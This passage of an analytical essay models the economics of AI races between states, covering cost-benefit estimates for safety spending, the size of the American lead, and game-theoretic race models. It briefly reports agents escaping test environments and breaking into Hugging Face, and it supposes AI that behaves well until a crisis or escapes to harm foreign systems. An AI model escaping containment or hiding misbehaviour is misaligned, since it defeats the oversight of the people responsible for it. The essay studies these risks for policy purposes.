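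The weakest step is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley don't derive from data. Instead, they ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the calculation can't be more certain than that judgement. The result also depends on the dollar value assigned to a year of healthy life. At $100,000, the cautious estimate of the benefit is $412 billion, which barely covers the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers often use for medical treatments, the whole package would fail a cost-benefit test on the cautious assumptions, though Shulman and Thornley believe that many of its parts would still pass.

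Research on AI safety and governance accounts for at most $10 billion of the package, and most of the rest is for biological threats. The package as a whole could therefore be worthwhile even if the AI part is not. But the AI part needs only a small effect to justify its cost. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point is valued at $646 billion, so $10 billion of spending pays for itself if it lowers that risk by about 1 in 65,000.

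Shulman and Thornley also describe a $1 trillion programme that would lower the risk by 0.1 points. On the cautious assumptions, the United States would lose by funding it alone, but a coalition that split the cost would gain. If each life is valued at $11.8 million and the lower discount is used, the programme would be worth about $1.6 trillion to Americans, and the United States should pay for it even without partners.

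None of this predicts what governments will do. *The value of a statistical life is not a good metric* objects that American agencies use the figure only in particular circumstances, and inconsistently, so it is a poor guide to how much the government wants to prevent a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley's own figures support the objection, since they put spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, far below what their analysis recommends. They blame the shortfall partly on politicians, who gain little from preventing disasters. A leader's losses may also differ from the nation's.

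### Whether AI risk is an externality

Many people who worry about AI would reject premise 3 outright. *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024), a donor guide from the charity Founders Pledge, argues that AI companies will keep enormous profits while society bears the losses. It compares these companies to chemical firms that pollute rivers and to large banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system.

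Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, disagreed in a comment on the guide. He argued that if AI threatens everyone's existence, it threatens the developers as well, so fully informed and rational developers might have no reason to race dangerously. He thought the main problem was ignorance, because the long-term effects of widespread AI use are hard to predict. A commenter on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, a 2025 essay in favour of restraint, likewise attributed disagreement over how fast to develop AI to different forecasts and views on the value of economic growth. In a true tragedy of the commons, all the developers would prefer to slow down together, but each would gain by breaking an agreement to do so.

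Barnett is right that developers would die too, but a company still has a much weaker selfish reason for caution than a state does. Suppose a company has 5,000 owners and employees. Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves five of them on average, which is worth $71 million at the official figure. If the reduction costs $100 billion, the company's people have no selfish reason to pay for it, while the United States would gain nearly fifty times what it spent. Very rich owners would pay more than most people for their own safety, but probably not enough to make up the difference.

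This explains how Jones can find a selfish case for national spending and still write of "huge externalities" from what AI companies do. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones described the companies' race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each company reasons that the others will continue whatever it does, and that it may be safer than they are.

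A government can make its companies take the nation's losses into account, as Shulman argued in his exchange with Critch. In a comment on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, he added that governments facing a foreign competitor would need to be much more convinced of the danger to restrain their companies, because even a state that would bear the full loss may accept some risk of it rather than come second.

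Barnett's view fits the case of the ministry with the empty depots almost perfectly, because the state that made the mistake bears the losses and would have prevented it had it known. Barnes's view fits the escaped AI, because even a state that foresaw the exact damage to foreign hospitals and banks would have little selfish reason to prevent it. In a takeover, Barnett is right that the builder has a great deal to lose, which can justify heavy spending on prevention by a large state. But the builder will still spend too little, as Barnes argues, because most of the victims live elsewhere.

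Barnett noted that the two views also call for different remedies. If the problem is ignorance, governments should study how AI is likely to develop and affect the world. If the problem is an externality, they could tax AI development or regulate it to similar effect. Those measures work on companies, but no one can tax a careless government, so other countries would have to use agreements or threats to protect themselves from its escaped AI.

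## How much of its chance of winning a state would give up for alignment

Jones, Shulman and Thornley priced safety in dollars, but in a race time is scarcer than money. A government willing to spend $100 billion on alignment might refuse to spend three months on it if the delay let a rival finish first. Premise 5, that a state gives up less for alignment than alignment is worth to it, therefore depends on how much of its chance of winning the state would trade for a safer AI.

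### A model of the trade

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A state wins the race with probability q. If it wins, its own AI causes a catastrophe with probability p. If the rival wins, the rival's AI causes one with probability r. A controlled win, in which the state comes first and its AI obeys, is worth W. A safe defeat, in which the rival comes first and keeps control of its AI, is worth L. A catastrophe is worth C, whoever causes it. The expected value of the race to the state is

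q[(1 − p)W + pC] + (1 − q)[(1 − r)L + rC].

Let W = 1, L = 0.2 and C = −1, so the state badly wants to win but would much rather lose safely than suffer a catastrophe. Let q = 0.5 and p = r = 0.2. Winning is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 on average, and losing is worth 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.04. Winning and losing are equally likely, so the race is worth 0.28 on average.

Now suppose an alignment programme would halve p to 0.1 but slow the state down. Winning would be worth 0.8 instead of 0.6. The state breaks even when

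0.8q − 0.04(1 − q) = 0.28,

which gives a q of about 0.38. It should therefore buy the programme as long as its chance of winning stays above 38 percent. In other words, it would give up nearly a quarter of its chance of winning to halve the danger from its own AI.

A more hostile state might consider defeat as bad as catastrophe, so that L = C. Every outcome except a controlled win is then equally bad, so the state maximises its chance of a controlled win, q(1 − p). Without the programme, that chance is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40. With the programme, q can fall to about 0.44 before it drops below 0.40. The hostile state would still give up about six percentage points of q for alignment, compared with twelve for the first state.

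The same 0.44 applies to a state that could live with defeat but is certain that its rival will lose control of its AI (r = 1), because for this state, too, losing always means the worst outcome. But if this state could give the rival an alignment technique that lowered r from 1 to 0.5 and left q unchanged, the value of the race to it would rise from −0.2 to 0.1. The hostile state would gain nothing from sharing the technique, since it minds a rival with an obedient AI as much as a catastrophe, so it may work hard to align its own AI and still refuse to help with anyone else's.

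If the state thought defeat even worse than catastrophe, with L at −2, it would let q fall only to 0.46. The more hostile the state is, the less q it will give up, but it will still give up some as long as it prefers a controlled win to a catastrophe. The size of the danger matters at least as much. A hostile state that puts p at 2 percent would give up only half a percentage point of q to halve p, so a leader who underestimates p will give up too little even if the rest of the calculation is sensible.

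The model leaves out the rival's response, which could be to speed up or to slow down too. It also treats control as all or nothing, but a real AI might obey its government in most matters and resist in a few. A state that came second might also have a capable, obedient AI a few months later.

### How bad defeat would be

The value of L depends on what advanced AI turns out to be. The Strange Loop Canon blog post *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* distinguishes a world of "mundane AI", in which the loser ends up roughly where Europe is now, from one in which AI is godlike and "losing is forever". If Europe's position is worth 0.5 to the state in the example, the state would accept a q as low as 0.33 to halve p. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, is more pessimistic about defeat and warns of an "authoritarian triumph" that American computing power would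 have helped cause.

A commenter on the blog post doubted that losing the race would be permanent, even if AI began to improve itself. A rival that reached that point a few months later could still overtake the leader if its AI improved faster, unless the leader had used those months to buy up the chips or otherwise stop the rival. If that is right, losing is less final than racing states fear, and they should be willing to give up more of their chance of winning for alignment.

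### The price of current safety demands

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how far existing proposals for AI safety laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would set the United States back. The proposals would mostly require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if so.

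Alexander estimated the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, nonprofits that already run similar tests, at $5 million and $15 million. He assumed a large company would spend $25 million on the same work. Training GPT-6, then OpenAI's next flagship model, would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure of 1 percent of training costs. He added perhaps another 1 percent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that reveal their location. If the United States could train a model 10 times as big as China's best without these rules, it could train one about 9.8 times as big with them.

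Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of that advantage, adding 2 percent to the cost of training shortens it by three to six days. He also considers that he might be wrong by a factor of ten, and that ten such costs might add up. Ten costs of 10 percent each would double the price of training and, by the same conversion, shorten the lead by roughly four to seven months, which could decide a close race.

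Export controls on chips affect the balance between the United States and China much more than any of these safety rules do. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the United States also allowed the sale of advanced chips to China, it would add only about twice as much.

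Washington has since tightened the rules to close a loophole that let Chinese companies draw up to a quarter of their computing power from Nvidia chips in other countries, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026). Losing the full quarter would turn a ninefold disadvantage in computing power into a twelvefold one.

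Strange Loop Canon accepts most of Alexander's points but argues that the direct cost of a rule is a poor guide to how much it slows a company down. Lawyers make up about 2.5 percent of Facebook's staff, for example, but the post argues that they hold the business back by far more than that. It adds that rules accumulate and that talented young researchers may avoid companies with many of them. These impressions are plausible, but the post doesn't measure the slowdown. It also fairly notes that Facebook presumably thinks its lawyers prevent enough trouble to be worth it.

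A bigger problem is that Alexander's estimate covers what campaigners were asking for in 2025, and hardly any of that would make an AI more obedient. A test can reveal that a model disobeys, but somebody then has to fix the model, and nobody knows what it would take to align systems far more capable than today's. It could take a few percent of computing power or several years of delay. Alexander accepts that rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially may come eventually, perhaps in the 2030s, when he expects China to have solved its chip shortage. His estimate is good evidence that a racing state can take today's precautions without giving up much of its chance of winning, but it is little evidence of how much the state would have to give up to solve alignment.

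### The size of the American lead

A state with a long lead can delay longer for alignment without being overtaken. Most estimates from late 2026 put the American lead over China at three to nine months.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model, which anyone can download. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the real gap between the United States and China could be longer or shorter.

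Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of the tasks they can complete, but this comparison includes models from any country. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the leading American labs six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. The lead looks smallest in Arena scores, which rank models by quality. A Stanford report that Futurism quotes found the top American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, though that percentage is hard to convert into months.

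The United States has a much larger lead in computing power, which Wang puts at roughly seven to one. The United States also leads in spending. Brookings, a think tank, reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. By Alexander's conversion, that advantage in computing power should give the United States a lead of at least ten months. The measured lead is shorter, perhaps because, as Alexander says, each country's advances quickly spread to the other or the other steals them.

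### How long a delay the lead would cover

The decision model can turn a lead into a maximum delay. Suppose the United States is three months ahead on average, but either side's project may run early or late, so that the final gap follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of six months. The United States then wins about 69 percent of the time, and each week of delay lowers its chance by a little more than one percentage point. With the earlier values for everything else, these are the longest delays it should accept:

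| What the delay achieves | If a safe defeat is worth 0.2 | If defeat is as bad as catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the risk from its own AI from 20 to 10 percent | 2.6 months | 1.3 months |
| Cuts that risk from 20 percent to zero | 4.1 months | 2.2 months |

By this standard, today's safety demands require a state to give up little of its chance of winning. Even if the United States thought defeat as bad as catastrophe, it should accept six days of delay to cut the risk from 20 to 18.6 percent. But it should not accept a six-month delay, even for perfect alignment, unless it put the risk at 55 percent or more. These results depend on the six-month standard deviation, which is a guess. If it were twelve months, each week of delay would reduce the chance of winning by less, and the hostile state would accept a delay of about two months, rather than 1.3, to halve the risk.

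### Paying with computing power

A state with plenty of chips may be able to work on alignment without losing months of its lead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, examines "pacing", or deliberately running research on the most advanced AI below its maximum speed while continuing to put AI to use. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's computing power and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Because extra chips speed up research less than proportionally, the American lab would do research perhaps 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.

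That advantage would leave the American lab a lot of computing power for safety. It could match the Chinese lab's research speed with about 29 percent of its computing power, which would keep its lead roughly constant. If it used twice as much for research as the Chinese lab, it would still pull further ahead and have 43 percent left for safety and security. Alexander's 2 percent is tiny by comparison. But extra computing power helps alignment only if the work can use it, for instance in experiments or automated research. If the work needs years of human thought, extra computing power won't help much.

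Parrack considers what might happen if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. If four American labs split the country's ninefold advantage equally and China put everything into one project, each American lab would have 2.25 times as much computing power as the Chinese project. That would still leave room for safety work, but less than a ninefold lead would.

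Theft is a more serious threat to the lead. Parrack warns that the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can copy American models or methods overnight, and that the leading labs are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state. Slowing down would give them time to improve their security, so a delay could reduce the chance of winning by less than it appears to. Alexander makes a similar point about SB 53, which requires companies to report how they secure the weights of unreleased models, since the same precautions keep spies out and stop AI from escaping.

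Alignment failures can also slow a developer down. Parrack recounts that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set the company back by weeks to months, far longer than the three to six days implied by Alexander's estimate. If OpenAI had spent two more weeks on alignment and prevented those setbacks, it might have finished sooner. In the model, such a programme both lowers p and raises q, so even a state that cared only about winning would adopt it.

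Alignment saves the United States less time than it saves OpenAI, because other American labs kept working during OpenAI's pauses. It also saves time only by preventing failures that people would notice. An AI that behaves well until a crisis causes no delays beforehand, so preventing its failure may still slow the state down in the race.

Lost time matters less to a state if its rival slows down too. In *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (American Enterprise Institute, September 2026), Hal Brands argues that if the United States is thinking about pacing AI development, it must also get serious about ensuring that China shows restraint in return.

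## When a shared catastrophe slows a race and when it does not

The single-state decision model held the rival's behaviour fixed. In a real race, if one state cuts its precautions to get ahead, the other may cut its own to keep up. Both then have more dangerous AI and the same chance of winning as before. If one state slows down, the other might slow down too, or it might try to overtake. Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of such races, but these researchers disagree about whether fear of a catastrophe that would ruin both sides makes either more careful.

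A racing state decides how fast to go and how much alignment work to do at that speed, and these decisions are easy to confuse. It may have chips to spare for the alignment work. The argument that a state needs its AI to obey it is mainly about alignment work, whereas most of the race models are about speed.

### Cutting safety when disaster hurts the winner

Most later models start from the one Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

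Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, the other teams get 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team with an enmity of 1 is in the position of the hostile state in the decision model.

Such a team can still have reason to cut safety, even though it gains nothing by winning with an AI it can't control. Suppose there are two teams, e and μ are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is. If both choose full safety, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, and the winner is certain to succeed. A team that then lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point, which adds 0.01 to its expected payoff. It also adds one point of risk, but that risk matters only if the team wins, which happens half the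 time, so it lowers that payoff by only 0.005. Both teams therefore cut their safety.

The cuts stop once winning has lost enough of its value. When safety is down to 0.5, the winner's AI fails half the time, so an extra point of winning is worth only 0.005 and further cuts no longer pay. In general, with n teams, the safety level at which no team gains by changing its choice alone (a Nash equilibrium) is

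s = μ / (e · n),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. In the example, each team still wins half the time, but its chance of a controlled win has fallen from 50 to 25 percent. Neither has gained anything from its cuts.

Even these bitter enemies keep half of the possible safety, because they want an AI that works. If enmity were 0.5, both would choose full safety. Five bitter enemies would keep only a fifth. If μ were close to zero, so that the race depended almost entirely on cutting corners, nobody would take any precautions. Self-interest can therefore lead a team to choose full safety, none or anything in between, depending on how much it minds losing and how much its precautions slow it down.

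*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) relaxes two of these assumptions. In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. If luck also plays a part, cutting corners gives less of an advantage, and the race is usually safer. The original model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the losers' systems can cause one too, the danger grows, because losers tend to be weaker teams that have cut more corners, and because every team is tempted to rely on the others' precautions.

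Sharing the prize would lower the danger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race in which each company promises to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leading company knows that it is 0.3 ahead in capability. It would choose a safety level of 0.3 without the promise, but 0.48 if all the companies had pledged half the prize and considered money going to those causes only 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Companies gain most from such a pledge when the competition is most dangerous. But Bova and colleagues admit that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it, and a state with a decisive military lead would be even harder to hold to its promise.

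### Why the size of the catastrophe can drop out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result, in which the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to when two racing states deploy their AI. The state that deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π its AI is aligned and brings it a benefit V. Otherwise both states lose D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

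first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D.

The loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. The state prefers to go first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

For example, let V be 100, I be 10, π be 0.8 and D be 1,000. Going first is worth −130 and going second −200. Both are losses, but going first is better by 70. If D rises to 10,000, the payoffs become −1,930 and −2,000, and the difference is still 70. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and this region widens as D grows. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to refrain.

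The cancellation depends on comparing both payoffs at the same moment. It supposes that if a state holds back, its rival will immediately deploy an AI that is just as dangerous. Yet in Tan's model the chance of alignment rises with the time spent on safety research. Suppose that waiting six months would raise π from 0.8 to 0.85, and that there is a probability w that the rival doesn't deploy in the meantime. Suppose also that the state goes on to lose the race anyway, which is the worst case for waiting. By waiting, it gives up its advantage of 70 but lowers its expected loss from catastrophe by w × 0.05 × D. It should deploy now only if

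70 > w · 0.05 · D.

If the rival is certain to deploy at once, w is zero and the catastrophe doesn't affect the state's choice, as Tan found. If w is 0.5 and D is 1,000, waiting saves only 25, so the state still deploys. If D is 10,000, waiting saves 250 and the state waits. Tan's result therefore no longer holds once waiting lowers the risk and the rival might wait too. It describes the last days of a close race better than the years before them.

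Tan partly agrees. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, the leading state could put safety first. But Tan expects this slower period to end in a rush to deploy, because a state that saw its rival about to succeed might launch an unsafe system in self-defence.

The catastrophe also matters if one side's AI is safer than the other's. Suppose a state believes that its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70 percent. With D at 1,000, this difference adds 100 to the value it places on going first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". The premium grows with D, so the state that most fears a catastrophe may hurry the most. By the same formula, a state that thought its own AI was more dangerous would have reason to hold back, but each side can easily believe that it is the careful one. Tan notes that the heads of Anthropic,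 OpenAI and xAI have all justified racing in roughly this way.

### When restraint can hold

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) are more hopeful in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the American think tank RAND. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates is first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which covers misuse and war as well as misalignment.

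Restraint can hold if

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B),

which means that the shared cost exceeds what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the gain is 24. A country's payoffs are then as follows:

| What the countries do | Payoff if c is 10 | Payoff if c is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 74 | 54 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 26 | 6 |
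| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both get 50 when they could have had 60 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, each country does best by matching the other's choice. This is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and a race are both stable and the difficulty is settling on the better of the two.

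A larger c never rules out a race in this model. A country whose rival has accelerated gains 24 by accelerating too, whether c is 30 or 3,000, because it suffers the loss c either way. The loss therefore cancels out of the comparison, much as it does in Tan's model. The two models agree about a state whose rival is already racing, but differ on whether the rival must be racing. Tan gives a similar explanation for the difference, which is that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race begins.

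Both results would change if a second racer made the danger worse. In the example, if the second country's acceleration lowered each country's payoff by another 25, the second country would do better to hold back even if its rival were racing. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it for future work. It seems likely to matter, since either of two hastily built AI systems could fail.

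Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until advanced AI arrives, so what careful development earns in the meantime counts too. Take the case where c is 10, which was a prisoner's dilemma. If advanced AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable as long as the baseline pace earns about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, the baseline pace must earn 14 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain the closer advanced AI is.

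*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a coordination game, which it calls a trust dilemma. The usual reason for racing is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and the paper argues that anyone who accepts this reason should also fear the race. An AI strong enough to overpower a great power would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. To give a state such a lead, the AI would probably have to improve extremely fast, which would leave very little time to work out how to control it. A rival that expected to be overpowered might also attack before the project was finished.

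Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the best choice even against a racing rival and so contradicts their text.) The payoffs only reflect how they think a sensible state would rank the outcomes. Leaders who expected to win quickly and safely could instead rank them as in a prisoner's dilemma.

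Katzke and Futerman also describe a state that would race even though it cares only about survival. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers China's success as bad as a loss of control, so it builds. It would hold back if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent, so inspections that lowered its estimate enough could end the race. Better alignment would make it less willing to hold back. If it cut its own risk to 5 percent, it would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 5 percent.

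Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad a loss of control must be for each kind of game to arise. Each of two states either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe, or races and accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe −C. The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the loser gets nothing. There are four possible outcomes:

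| Outcome | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, and each would pause even if the other raced |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects a race |
| Preemption | Both race |
| Subversion | The leading state pauses and the trailing state races |

When the states are level, the winner takes all and luck plays only a small part, these formulas imply that both states race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. A catastrophe must therefore be almost nine times as bad as a safe win is good before fear alone stops a race that has already begun.

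If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. If luck matters twice as much, they drop to about 0.8 and 2.2. This agrees with Emery and colleagues' findings on races in which a small lead doesn't decide the winner.

The gap between the states matters too. At a C of 2.5, two evenly matched states are in the Trust outcome. If one is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both pause, it will pause, but the other will race to catch up. The state that is behind may also have other reasons to take that risk.

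### Changing speed along the way

In most of these models each side chooses once, but *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can change speed at any time and can see each other's progress. The danger depends on how far the more capable company's capabilities exceed a safety threshold. This threshold represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, and it rises steadily regardless of what the companies do. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

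When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, the companies may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. When the hazard is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leading company stops at a chosen distance above the threshold and waits until either safety or its rival catches up. A large shared catastrophe slows the race here because the leader can stop the danger from growing by pausing. It does not slow the race in Tan's model, because a state that holds back there does not prevent any of the harm.

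Suppose that if two companies both raced at full speed, each one's profits would grow by 20 percent a year, and that the safety threshold rises at 60 percent of full speed. If both paced themselves to match the threshold exactly, they would face no risk and their profits would still grow by 12 percent a year. Racing adds 8 percentage points of growth, so if running ahead of the threshold carried a constant hazard of catastrophe, both would prefer pacing only if that hazard exceeded 8 percent a year. Even then, each might race for fear that the other would. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, but that fear can keep a race going even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

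Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model, because a company that can hide its latest systems for a while can build up a lead before its rival can respond. Armstrong and colleagues concluded the opposite, that more information can make a race more dangerous. In their example with two bitter enemies, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when nobody knows anyone's capability and 67 percent when everybody knows everybody's, because teams that discover they are close in capability take fewer safety precautions. They also found that bitter enemies tend to be safer if each team knows only its own capability than if everybody knows everybody's. Emery and colleagues found that this advantage of private knowledge holds only when a tiny lead is decisive. Otherwise public knowledge is often safer, since teams that learn they are far apart compete less.

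The models also differ in whether a team can respond to what it learns about its rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team learns its rival's position and then makes its only choice, so it can't reward restraint or respond if the rival speeds up. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can do both. Monitoring is therefore more likely to help states if it begins early enough for them to react.

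### The uncounted hazard and the contest for the prize

A company may race because much of the harm from its haste would fall on others, or because it wants to win. Gan gives the most detailed account of how these two motives work together. In Gan's model, three AI companies go through a takeoff period that runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

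Slowing down gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability arrives, but it also means the company spends more months running systems that are already dangerous. Gan calls the net reduction in hazard from one more month of delay the "value of a month".

A month of delay reduces a company's expected payoff by 0.25 percent because the payoff comes later, and by another 2.5 percent because the company becomes less likely to win the prize, for a total of 2.75 percent. But the company counts only a third of the harm its speed does, since the rest falls on its two rivals. It will therefore accept the delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

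If a common rule slows all three companies equally, nobody's chance of winning falls, and the companies together count all of the harm to themselves. They should then accept a month's delay even if it lowers the hazard by only 0.25 percent. The racing companies therefore finish the takeoff in 18 months, while the rule that is best for them jointly would stretch it to 69.

That rule nearly halts capability research, leaving it only 0.06 percent of computing power. Even if a common rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best such rule would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent.

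Gan then removes each motive in turn. The table gives the chance of catastrophe when the danger at full speed is 75 percent and when it is 25 percent. The two middle figures in the last column follow from the shares Gan reports.

| Motives at work | 75 percent case | 25 percent case |
|---|---|---|
| Both the contest and the uncounted hazard | 75 | 25 |
| Only the uncounted hazard | 12 | about 10 |
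| Only the contest | 33 | about 8 |
| Neither (the common rule) | 6 | 4 |

The share of the risk reduction that comes from removing the contest depends heavily on which change is made first. In the 75 percent case, removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 points, which is 91 percent of the 69-point reduction that the common rule would achieve. If the companies first count all the harm from their own research, the risk drops to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. In the 25 percent case, the contest's share is 69 percent when it is removed first and 20 percent when it is removed second. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent in the 75 percent case and 44 percent in the 25 percent case.

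The order matters because the two motives multiply each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the harm demands three times as much safety as it otherwise would in return for any loss, including the loss of its chance at the prize. Removing either motive therefore removes most of the risk, so it makes little sense to ask which one is to blame. In a race between states, an agreement to share the prize and an agreement to compensate each other for accidents could each reduce the risk a lot without the other.

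Gan chose most of the inputs rather than measuring them. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies would devote half their computing power to capability research, then sets the strength of the contest at the level that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be to explain such a fast race, given the other assumptions, but it isn't evidence that the contest is that strong.

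The conclusion also changes when the danger is small. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, then even without any contest the companies would race at least as fast as Gan assumes, because they prefer to be paid sooner and ignore the harm to one another. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is 5 to 10 percent, though these estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed.

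These numbers don't apply directly to states. With two companies instead of three, the race takes about 28 months and the risk is 53 percent, which suggests that a race between two great powers might be slower. But a state may care much more than a company about coming first. If a head start counted for twice as much, the three companies would finish in under 15 months with a risk of 81 percent. Gan also leaves out all losses beyond the companies' own stakes, whereas a state would count the deaths of its citizens.

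Restraint by one side achieves some of what a common rule would. If one of the three companies slows to the rule's pace, the other two still spend 35 percent of their computing power on research, down from 50 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if the rule bound all three.

Complete openness would remove both motives in Gan's model. If every company published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and each would share in all the danger its work created. Rival states would have to give each other the secrets they most want to keep.

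### Alignment spending at a given pace

None of these models lets a racing state choose how much to spend on alignment without slowing down. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, any increase in safety slows development. In Fudenberg and Koh's, safety improves without anyone spending on it. Roussel and colleagues fix the danger of racing at 15 percent, so a state can lower it only by pausing. They suggest adding the option to continue with more attention to safety, and expect states to choose it in a narrow range of circumstances.

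Tan also leaves the choice of safety spending to later work, but the payoffs in Tan's model can be used to calculate what a state would gain from it. If a state expects to deploy first, and V is 100 and D is 1,000, raising π from 0.80 to 0.81 makes the state one percentage point more likely to gain 100 and one point less likely to lose 1,000, so the improvement is worth 11. If D is 10,000, it is worth 101. The size of the catastrophe had no effect on when this state deployed, but it greatly affects how much the state should spend on making deployment safer. If the state is unsure of deploying first, these values shrink in proportion to its chance of doing so, but they don't cancel out.

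A state can therefore race recklessly and still fund alignment work out of self-interest alone. This is roughly what the private-good argument implies, and Tan's cancellation doesn't refute it. The argument is weaker where alignment work competes with speed for the same researchers or chips, because the state then faces the same trade-off as the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

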